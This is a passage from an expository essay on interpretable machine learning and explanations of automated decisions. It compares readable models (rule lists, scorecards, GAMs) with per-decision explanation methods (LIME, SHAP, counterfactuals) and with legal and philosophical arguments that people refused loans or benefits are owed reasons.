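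Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently readable. A large enough one can be less transparent than a small neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise concludes that no type of model is always simulable.

A reader who looks at one weight at a time can misread even a short linear model. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the two points that the lender's scorecard gives for each year at an address could shrink or vanish if the scorecard also included the applicant's age.

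### Models designed for reading

Researchers in this camp mostly offer three kinds of model. The first is the *rule list*, a short chain of if-then statements. Rudin's example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
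3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, with an algorithm called CORELS. The algorithm looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least one training case in a hundred to earn its place. Older methods add rules one at a time and never reconsider the whole, so they may use 200 conditions where five would do. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem in general, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

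The second kind is the scorecard. People have made these by hand since at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners for parole and counted being a "recent immigrant" against them. An algorithm called RiskSLIM now learns scorecards from data. It restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and adds a penalty for each item with nonzero points. One of its scorecards for rearrest within three years has five items, including minus one point for being 40 or older. Its totals run from −1, a risk of 11.9 percent, to 4, a risk of 95.3 percent. Analysts sometimes round the weights of an ordinary linear model as a shortcut, but Rudin warns that this tends to lose accuracy.

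The third and most flexible kind is the *generalized additive model* (GAM), which replaces each weight with a curve:

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution, and g converts the prediction y to a scale on which the contributions add up. The hypothetical scorecard has one such curve, for time at an address, which levels off after ten years. A GAM with pairwise terms also includes functions of two inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Such a term could deduct fewer points for a missed payment if the applicant has lived at the same address for ten years rather than three. A reader can plot each curve as a line and each pairwise term as a coloured map.

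Rich Caruana and colleagues call such models *intelligible*, which Lipton equates with decomposable. The most widely used version is Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which fits the curves with many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM's account of a single decision is exact because the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

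### Asthma and the pneumonia model

The camp's standard example also comes from Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. As Lipton recounts, the model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept them alive.

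An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, since test records from the same hospitals contain the same pattern. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, and a doctor who sees that it lowers the predicted risk will ask why. Someone could find the same fault in a black box by switching "asthma" from no to yes and watching the predicted risk fall, but they would first have to suspect asthma. The additive model shows the term to anyone who reads through the list, though finding the fault still takes medical knowledge and the patience to look at every term.

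### Rudin's argument about accuracy

Many developers accept an opaque model because they assume it predicts better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and missed payments.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, while the rule list above uses only age, sex and prior offences. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain mistakes. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being mistyped, about 73 percent of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

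Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably be readable if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that a short public model can match a secret one, but not how the list would compare with 500 trees trained on the same records. On that question, Rudin cites two other studies, in which standard and interpretable methods predicted recidivism about equally well. Matching COMPAS also does not make the list a good basis for jailing anyone. The list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences, though any defence lawyer can see that it does.

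Rudin also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading its models, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, who helped build an additive model that won a prize there, the readable models performed as well as the black boxes.

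Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. With finite data, many models may come within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy while disagreeing about individual cases. Rudin calls this group the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument makes this plausible but does not prove it, and Rudin qualifies it with "if this theory holds." Even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to find.

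The abundance of equally accurate models also limits what a reader can learn from the one the deployer chooses. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate GAMs can show users very different curves. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several ways data fail to determine the curves and urges restraint in calling these models interpretable. Suppose two scorecards predict repayment equally well, but one deducts 15 points for a missed payment and the other deducts 5. The lender can say what its scorecard does, but not that 15 points is the true measure of the risk a missed payment adds. A rejected applicant might object that an equally good model would have approved the loan.

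### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For tables of data, requiring a model that people can understand usually reduces accuracy only modestly, and sometimes too little to matter. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. It used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91 percent. It also measured how far the lowest error on each dataset was below each model's error. The table shows some of the results for models with tuned settings.

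| Model | Can people read it? | Elo rating | Average distance to the lowest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1450 | 9.0% |
| EBM (additive, with pairs) | Term by term | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | No | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Linear model | If it has few inputs | 882 | 31.4% |

Based on these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about four out of five datasets, though many of those wins may be narrow. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". The two results are compatible because a readable model can be as good as any on a particular problem even if readable models perform worse on average.

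The difference in accuracy can be small. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random person with a past heart attack above a random person without one. The EBM scored 0.843, a plain linear method scored 0.8405, and the best of the ten, an opaque neural network, scored 0.844. Removing two inputs that mostly reflect an existing diagnosis had lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the models.

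The same study tested whether being able to read a model makes it easier to fix. With a single threshold for both sexes, the EBM identified 75.4 percent of past heart attacks among women and 89.0 percent among men. The researchers nearly closed this gap by editing the model's terms and adjusting its starting value for each sex. But setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, including for opaque boosted trees. The readable terms were more useful for diagnosing the gap. They showed that sex acted together with age, general health and smoking, and deleting the sex terms alone left a gap of about four percentage points.

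These results are stronger evidence for models that are readable term by term than for models small enough to work through by hand. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and sorted the methods by Lipton's levels. The EBM, which they class as decomposable but not simulable, came first. It led clearly in predicting quantities but only slightly in yes-or-no classification, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. A lender might therefore lose little accuracy by choosing a small tree over an EBM. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy the lender would lose compared with the 500 trees.

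Even the EBM's readability is disputed. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that its curves are often so jagged that nobody can compare them with what experts know, and proposes limiting each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or valley. In a test on bike rentals, an EBM without pairwise terms had a typical error of 99.8, and adding them cut this to 49.4. Koike's model, with 15 smooth terms, had an error of 66.0. So the trade-off between accuracy and readability, which looks small when an EBM is compared with boosted trees, can reappear when a reader wants simpler curves.

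The loss of accuracy also grows when many inputs matter only in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, because a GAM with pairs cannot represent an effect that depends on five inputs together. Competing models are also improving. Tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables, led on the smaller datasets in Erickson and colleagues' comparison. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that they often beat boosted trees, but their workings are opaque.

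A particular lender can't tell from an average how much performance it would lose by using a readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much performance improves with each increase in complexity. This takes little computing time, since the EBM in Erickson and colleagues' comparison typically trained in under five seconds per thousand records with default settings. Unless the competitor with 500 trees runs this test on its own loan data, it has little basis for saying that it needs them.

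### Text, images and language models

The argument is much weaker for text and images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model whose inputs are pixels fails Lipton's second level. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so an additive model that gives points for "good" will misread "not good". Raj (2025), in *Clarifying Model Transparency*, shows that methods can highlight the words that swayed a classifier of film reviews, while the classifier as a whole stays unreadable. Large language models have billions of parameters, and no model that a person could read comes close to their abilities.

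Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images and proposes building some readability into them. One such network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built on. A viewer can follow the final sum, but a deep network still computes the features behind each similarity, and nobody can work through that computation by hand.

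A lender could use a language model to extract an applicant's income from bank statements and pass the figure to the scorecard. People could still follow how the scorecard adds up its points, but an applicant whose income was extracted incorrectly would need to challenge the language model's extraction, which they could not follow.

Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too readily, since patients may gain more from a better diagnosis than from a model their doctor can understand. He also observes that human minds have none of the three kinds of transparency. A bank that replaces an opaque model with a loan officer's judgement does not make its decisions more transparent in this sense.

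### Who can use a readable model, and what they must see

This view mainly serves people who build, use or examine models professionally. Developers can find faults like the asthma term. Expert staff can see what a model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Reviewers can check whether a forbidden input appears in the model. Applicants can use a scorecard with three items, but few could learn much from 30 curves. Only experiments can show whether seeing a model helps any of these groups predict what it will do.

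All of them need the model itself (every rule, point or curve) and definitions of the inputs. Lipton's third level also requires the training procedure. None of this includes the threshold, so a lender could publish its whole table of points and the applicant who scored 35 would still not know how far short that score fell.

Companies that sell predictions have a reason to resist using readable models. Rudin suggests paying the makers of readable models a lump sum and proposes two possible legal duties. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

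Companies also argue that people will game a public model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the person's creditworthiness does. Lipton's account of real credit scores suggests this is hard to achieve. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, but not their ability to repay, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

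## The view that an explanation of each output is enough

On another view, the competitor can keep its 500 trees instead of replacing them with a readable model, and explain each decision separately, as people already do. A loan officer can tell an applicant that a missed payment was the reason for a refusal without knowing which neurons fired. A record of every bit that passed through the program would help the applicant no more than a scan of the loan officer's brain. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses this comparison to argue that explanation is "distinct" from transparency.

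### Three questions and a separate system

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked at what American law expects when it makes people explain their decisions. They concluded that it mostly wants to know whether and how particular factors affected the result. A useful explanation therefore answers at least one of three questions, all of which have answers for the applicant with 35 points:

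- *What were the main factors?* The missed payment, the income and the time at the address.
- *Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* Yes. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have had 50 points and the loan.
- *Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?* A neighbour with the same income and the same three years at the address got the loan, because the neighbour had never missed a payment.

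Anyone who can run a model can look for such answers by changing the inputs and watching the output. To find out whether race affected a refusal, an examiner can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race played a part, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law requires no further information about the model. They add that this test can miss the influence of race, because a model that never receives an applicant's race may reconstruct it from other data, such as shopping habits. They therefore want deployers to collect protected characteristics for testing, under rules that forbid any other use.

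They propose treating the *explanation system* as separate from the model. It takes the same input and produces a simple rule that makes its own predictions. Suppose the competitor's explanation system produces the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns less than 3,000 euros". An examiner could invent 1,000 applicants who closely resemble the real one and count how often the rule and the trees agree. A regulator could then require agreement in, for example, 95 percent of cases and allow more complicated logic in the rest. How well real explanation methods match their models is disputed, but this proposal makes the match measurable.

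Explanations also take work to provide. A doctor who gets sued can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis, though the account may not be truthful. Reconstructing a model's reasons takes stored data, which its designers have to plan for. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would therefore, for now, require explanations from AI systems only where the law requires them from people. They argue that society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when finding an error would make a difference, and when there is some reason to suspect one. By this standard, a smart toaster would not have to explain why the bread is ready. A loan refusal clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is a problem, because an applicant may need the explanation to discover the error.

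### LIME: a simple model around one case

A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one applicant, much as a short stretch of a winding road is almost straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built a method on this idea and called it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms that a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of a photograph.
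2. Create many variations of the case at random, for instance by deleting words.
3. Run the model on each variation and record the output.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is smaller the more the variation differs from the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the recorded outputs.

The weight of a variation z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original case, D measures how far apart the two are, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

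Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The first part adds up g's squared errors over all the variations, giving more weight to variations closer to the original case. The second part, Ω, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make this penalty infinite for any g that uses more than a fixed number of inputs.

With a loan application, an analyst can vary the numbers directly. For the applicant with 35 points, the variations might have incomes between 2,000 and 2,800 euros, one to five years at the address, and up to two missed payments. LIME would then arrive at

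score = 20 + income / 100 + 2 × years − 15 × missed payments

This matches the scorecard exactly, because within that range the scorecard is a weighted sum. If the variations also included people with 20 years at the same address, LIME would assign less than 2 points to each year, since years after the tenth add nothing. The analyst's choice of σ determines how much weight those distant cases get.

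The formula would only approximate the 500 trees, but it would be quick to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a 1,000-tree model in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variations.

They also used LIME to expose a bad model. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94 percent of the posts they had held back for testing. But LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. This discovery resembles the one about asthma in the pneumonia model, but it did not require a readable model.

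The first step limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, a list of patches cannot explain the label.

### Shapley values: dividing the score among the inputs

LIME leaves its weights to the analyst's judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) sought a firmer basis in the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Their method, SHAP, treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's average output and its output for one person.

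The calculation starts with none of the applicant's details, when the best guess is the average score. It then reveals the details one at a time and records how much each one moves the expected score. Since the order can matter, it does this for every possible order and takes the average. As a formula, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include i. v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

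Suppose applicants to the first lender receive on average 30 points for income and 10 for their address, and lose 3 for missed payments. With the 20 starting points, the average score is 57.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average points | Applicant's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 24 | 30 | −6 |
| Time at current address | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | −12 |
| **Score, with 20 starting points** | **35** | **57** | **−22** |

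The order makes no difference here because the scorecard just adds up its points. Revealing the missed payment at any point replaces an expected −3 with −15, which lowers the score by 12.

In the 500 trees, the order could matter a lot. A model might have an expected score of 60 with nothing known, 50 if only the income is known, 45 if only the missed payment is known, and 25 with both. If the income comes first, it accounts for −10 and the missed payment for −25. If the missed payment comes first, it accounts for −15 and the income for −20. The Shapley values are the averages, −15 for the income and −20 for the missed payment, which add up to the whole drop from 60 to 25.

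Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The shares must add up to the model's output. A missing input must get no share. And if the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof gives a unique solution only after someone has chosen v, the rule for what to expect when some inputs are unknown. The v used in the table treats the inputs as unrelated. If people with low incomes miss payments more often, an analyst could choose a v in which a low income also lowers the expected points for missed payments. Part of the −12 would then move from the missed payment to the income, although the scorecard and the applicant would be the same.

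Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs form only 8 groups, but for the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's model, the number of groups has 95 digits. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes ways around this, such as sampling some of the groups and using shortcuts for particular types of model. One method, KernelSHAP, is a version of LIME with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula.

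American lenders could have calculated the shares in the table long before SHAP. Regulation B, a US rule, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary published by the Federal Reserve accepts several ways of picking those reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. A lender using this method would list the missed payment first, then the income, then the address. Another is to compare the applicant with those who only just passed, which might produce a different order.

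Applicants can easily misread such shares. A −12 next to "missed payments" compares the applicant with the average applicant, who also loses a few points for missed payments. A clean record would therefore have raised the score by more than 12 points, to 50. An applicant who just adds back the 12 may conclude that the score would have reached only 47, which is still too low. Applicants probably want a comparison with the threshold instead.

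### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation makes that comparison by stating which changed inputs would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. According to Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the method has since become the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about themselves. The EU's Court of Justice has mentioned this kind of information as one possible way to explain a credit decision.

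The applicant with 35 points needs 15 more, and there are several ways to get them:

| Change | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payment | 20 + 24 + 6 − 0 = 50 | Approved |
| Income of 3,900 euros | 20 + 39 + 6 − 15 = 50 | Approved |
| Ten or more years at the address | 20 + 24 + 20 − 15 = 49 | Refused |
| Income of 3,300 euros and six years at the address | 20 + 33 + 12 − 15 = 50 | Approved |

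The attribution shows only that the address lowered the applicant's score by 4 points compared with the average, so it doesn't show that more years at the address can never be enough.

For a larger model, a computer has to search. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real input and y′ the output the person wants. The first part penalises any x′ that misses the desired output, and the second penalises any x′ that is far from the real person. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. Standard methods make this fast for neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. The output of the 500 trees changes in jumps, so the competitor would need a different search, such as trying out many variations.

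The result depends heavily on how the search measures distance. One euro and one year are not comparable, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of people from the median person:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This tends to produce short explanations, because it favours changing a few inputs over changing all of them slightly. If the MAD is 500 euros for income and two years for time at the address, raising the income to 3,900 euros gives a distance of 1,500 / 500 = 3. Staying at the address until the tenth year and earning 100 euros more would also bring approval, but the distance would be 7 / 2 + 100 / 500 = 3.7.

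The formula fails for the missed payment because it divides by zero. An average of −3 points means that at least four out of five applicants have never missed a payment, so the MAD is zero. The lender therefore has to choose a scale by hand. A clean record is the nearest route to approval if one missed payment counts as a distance of 1, but the higher income is nearer if it counts as 5.

An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that a poor choice of distance can produce impossible results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give a student an average prediction. With a simple measure of distance, race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, came out as 0.3 for one student. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the search produced an earlier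 grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

Dividing by the MAD solved the problem with the grades, and the counterfactuals then mostly changed the exam score. For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn, however, that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

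The method is not yet reliable for images. People often can't see any difference between a photograph and the nearest version of it that a model classifies differently. Researchers use almost the same search to create pictures that fool image classifiers.

### What the deployer can keep, and whom this serves

These methods appeal to deployers for practical reasons. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) list several in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* before criticising them. A deployer can use a model of any complexity, keep the same method of explanation when it replaces the model, and generate the explanations automatically. It also protects its trade secrets and makes the system harder to game, because it discloses only the inputs mentioned in the explanation. For example, the letter "with an income of 3,900 euros, you would have received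 the loan" does not reveal that the lender also considers how long people have lived at their address.

A counterfactual gives the affected person a short statement about facts they know. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. They would provide a counterfactual with every automated decision, including favourable ones and those in which a human took part. This is far more than Doshi-Velez and colleagues would demand, and it also helps applicants who have no reason yet to suspect an error. The broader demand makes sense if an explanation takes a fraction of a second of computing time rather than an hour of a doctor's time.

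Counterfactuals also suit laypeople better than lists of shares. Huang and Grote cite psychological research that children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. Counterfactuals are also easier to check than LIME's simple model, because running the changed application through the trees once is enough.

LIME and SHAP are probably more useful to developers and to staff who work with a model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor using a program that diagnoses a patient with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this with what they know about the patient.

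### Who chooses the counterfactual?

The applicant with 35 points could receive any of three true explanations, and someone has to choose which one to send. Barocas and colleagues object that this gives the decision-maker a new kind of power. Two lenders with different data may scale the inputs differently, so that one treats an extra 5,000 dollars of income as equal to a year in the same job and the other uses 10,000 dollars. They could then give the same person different advice, both truthfully. A lender could also choose the explanation that benefits itself. If it offers loans at several interest rates, it can explain how to qualify for the most profitable loan, and the applicant may never learn that a cheaper one was within reach.

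An explanation can omit inputs that matter as much as the ones it mentions. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only about the income of 3,900 euros, and the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays that amount. The applicant's time at the address falls to zero, so the score is 20 + 39 + 0 − 15 = 44 and the lender refuses again.

Choosing the change that is easiest for the applicant can hide other reasons for the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old whose application would have succeeded at the age of 50. Since applicants can't change their age, a helpful explanation might suggest cancelling some credit cards instead. The applicant could act on that advice, but might never find out that age had counted against them.

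Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. Others would let people specify which changes are possible for them, or try out changes in an interactive tool. Each of these measures makes the explanation more useful but also reveals more about the model. If the first lender let applicants enter any values and see the resulting score, five entries could be enough to reconstruct the whole scorecard, though copying the 500 trees would take far more. As a compromise, Huang and Grote propose letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times.

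The objection undermines the idea that software can produce the explanation without anyone making a judgement. It does not refute the claim that a deployer can explain a decision without opening the model, since all three explanations are true. It counts more heavily against the first lender than against the competitor, because the first lender could publish three short rules and let applicants work out every counterfactual themselves. If it sends a single sentence instead, it has chosen to withhold the rest. The competitor has no such rules to publish. Barocas and colleagues would require any deployer, at a minimum, to disclose how it generates its explanations. The applicant would then at least know, for example, that the lender had considered only changes in income.

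## The view that the affected person is owed reasons

The refused applicant can know how the lender arrived at 35 points and still ask why one missed payment should take off 15. Some lawyers and philosophers think this is the question that matters. They hold that a decision-maker owes the affected person a justification, and that the rules behind the decision must be defensible. A readable model does not supply a justification. A scorecard that took off 15 points for being left-handed would be just as easy to read, and an attribution method would faithfully attribute part of the result to left-handedness.

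In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to assess whether a decision is justified. The methods only describe what a model does, so someone still has to judge from that description whether the decision is justified.

### Readable rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, show why that step is difficult by separating two properties that critics of algorithms often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to follow in practice, as with the 500 trees. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but cannot think of a sensible reason why they should hold. A scorecard that gave ten points for eating pears at breakfast would be nonintuitive, even though anyone could add up the points.

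Describing the rules clearly is enough to deal with inscrutability, but a nonintuitive rule needs an explanation of why it is what it is. Selbst and Barocas find that existing laws and technical methods concentrate almost entirely on description.

People usually fill the gap with intuition. This worked for the pneumonia model because any doctor knows that asthma does not protect the lungs. If the model had instead predicted a lower risk for patients with skin cancer, a doctor could not have told whether that was an error in the data or a discovery.

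People also come up with intuitive explanations too easily. One study found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The company's chief analytics officer suggested that installing Firefox is the mark of an informed consumer. This is plausible, but it proves nothing. While writing about an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and that either version was convincing. They add that restricting models to genuine causes would not help much, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

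Computer scientists tend to keep a relationship that predicts well but that nobody can explain, unless it looks wrong. Some lawyers would reject it unless someone can explain it. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model selects applicants by their taste in music, which correlates both with job performance and with membership of a legally protected group. They think a court should assume that musical taste stands for the group unless the employer can show what else it stands for. Selbst and Barocas object that it might reflect some legitimate trait that nobody has identified yet. That is possible, but the stricter default still seems better for loans and jobs, because it makes the lender or employer, which has the data, responsible for finding out, while a refused applicant has no means of doing so.

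Selbst and Barocas want to supplement intuition with documentation in which developers record what they were trying to achieve, under what constraints, and how both shaped the model. For the scorecard, such a document might show that the lender set the 15 points after comparing how past borrowers had repaid, or that it copied them from an older table without checking.

### Open files and stated reasons

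Lawyers who study government have long distinguished access to information from the giving of reasons. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) call the first *fishbowl transparency*, which lets the public see what officials know and do, and the second *reasoned transparency*, in which officials explain why they do it. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's fraud model had a great deal of fishbowl transparency, but nothing they obtained gave a reason for counting a welfare recipient's language skills.

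Coglianese and Lehr conclude that American law requires nothing close to total transparency of either kind. In their view, an agency that uses an opaque model can meet its duty to give reasons by explaining the model's purpose, design and basic functioning. That explanation may well satisfy a court reviewing a whole programme, but it gives much less to a person the programme has turned down, since the model's purpose and design are the same for everyone.

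*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) starts from the individual decision. In Denmark, parents who stay at home to care for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness can claim compensation for lost earnings. Suppose a municipality rejects a claim because it does not consider the illness serious. Its explanation has to connect the facts about the child's disease with the criteria in the statute, which Olsen and colleagues call legal explainability. It does not have to show how a caseworker or a program first arrived at the idea of rejecting the claim, which they call causal explainability.

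They trace the duty to give reasons, which exists in some form in most legal systems, to citizens' need to challenge decisions in court. The duty also makes officials check whether the facts meet the legal test, because they must write down how the facts meet it.

### Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy

A private lender is not a public authority, and no statute says how many points a missed payment should cost. The most developed argument that private decision-makers can owe reasons too comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which covers three abilities:

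- *Representation* is having a say in what the rules are.
- *Accountability* is getting mistakes and unfair treatment corrected.
- *Agency* is planning one's own conduct so as to meet the rules.

These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh accepts that an interest gives rise to a right only if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably refuse to bear the burden the right imposes.

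The condition about alternatives is the hardest to meet, because evidence of unfairness might be enough without any explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most people with so little evidence and no lawyer for a father would probably have let the matter drop. To contest the rejections, they would have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the work.

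Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. A *rule-based normative explanation* states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. The lender might write, "Our records show that you missed a payment. We take off 15 points for that because borrowers who missed one have defaulted more often." The applicant can then dispute the record, the claim about borrowers, or whether 15 points is a fair deduction.

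A *rule-based causal explanation* states the rule and what generally causes the result the rule is meant to reward. A lender, for example, would state its rule for granting loans and describe what tends to help people repay them. A counterfactual describes only what would change the model's output, so a person who follows one may get a better score but still have the same difficulty repaying.

### What it would cost to give reasons to everyone

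Individual, carefully argued letters would be expensive, while short standard ones might be useless. Vredenburgh tries to avoid both problems by asking only for a high-level description of the rules, and cites a case in which that was enough. The Australian government detected welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 13,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned 500 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. The government sent out many mistaken debt notices as a result. After campaigners publicised the method, people could recognise and correct the error without being told how the algorithm had handled their own case.

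Many people would still need help to use such information, so Vredenburgh would give them free access to experts and advocates. Caseworkers have often done this job in welfare offices, and an adviser who sees hundreds of files can spot patterns that no single applicant could. Existing duties to give reasons in credit and employment law suggest that lenders and employers can afford to write explanations. But they are little guide to what an adviser for every refused borrower would cost, and Vredenburgh offers no estimate. Where a system distributes benefits and each decision matters less, the adviser could be an AI system.

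When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. On this reading, US law treats credit as an entitlement. The competitor could then keep its 500 trees only if it could give applicants a usable and roughly accurate summary of them.

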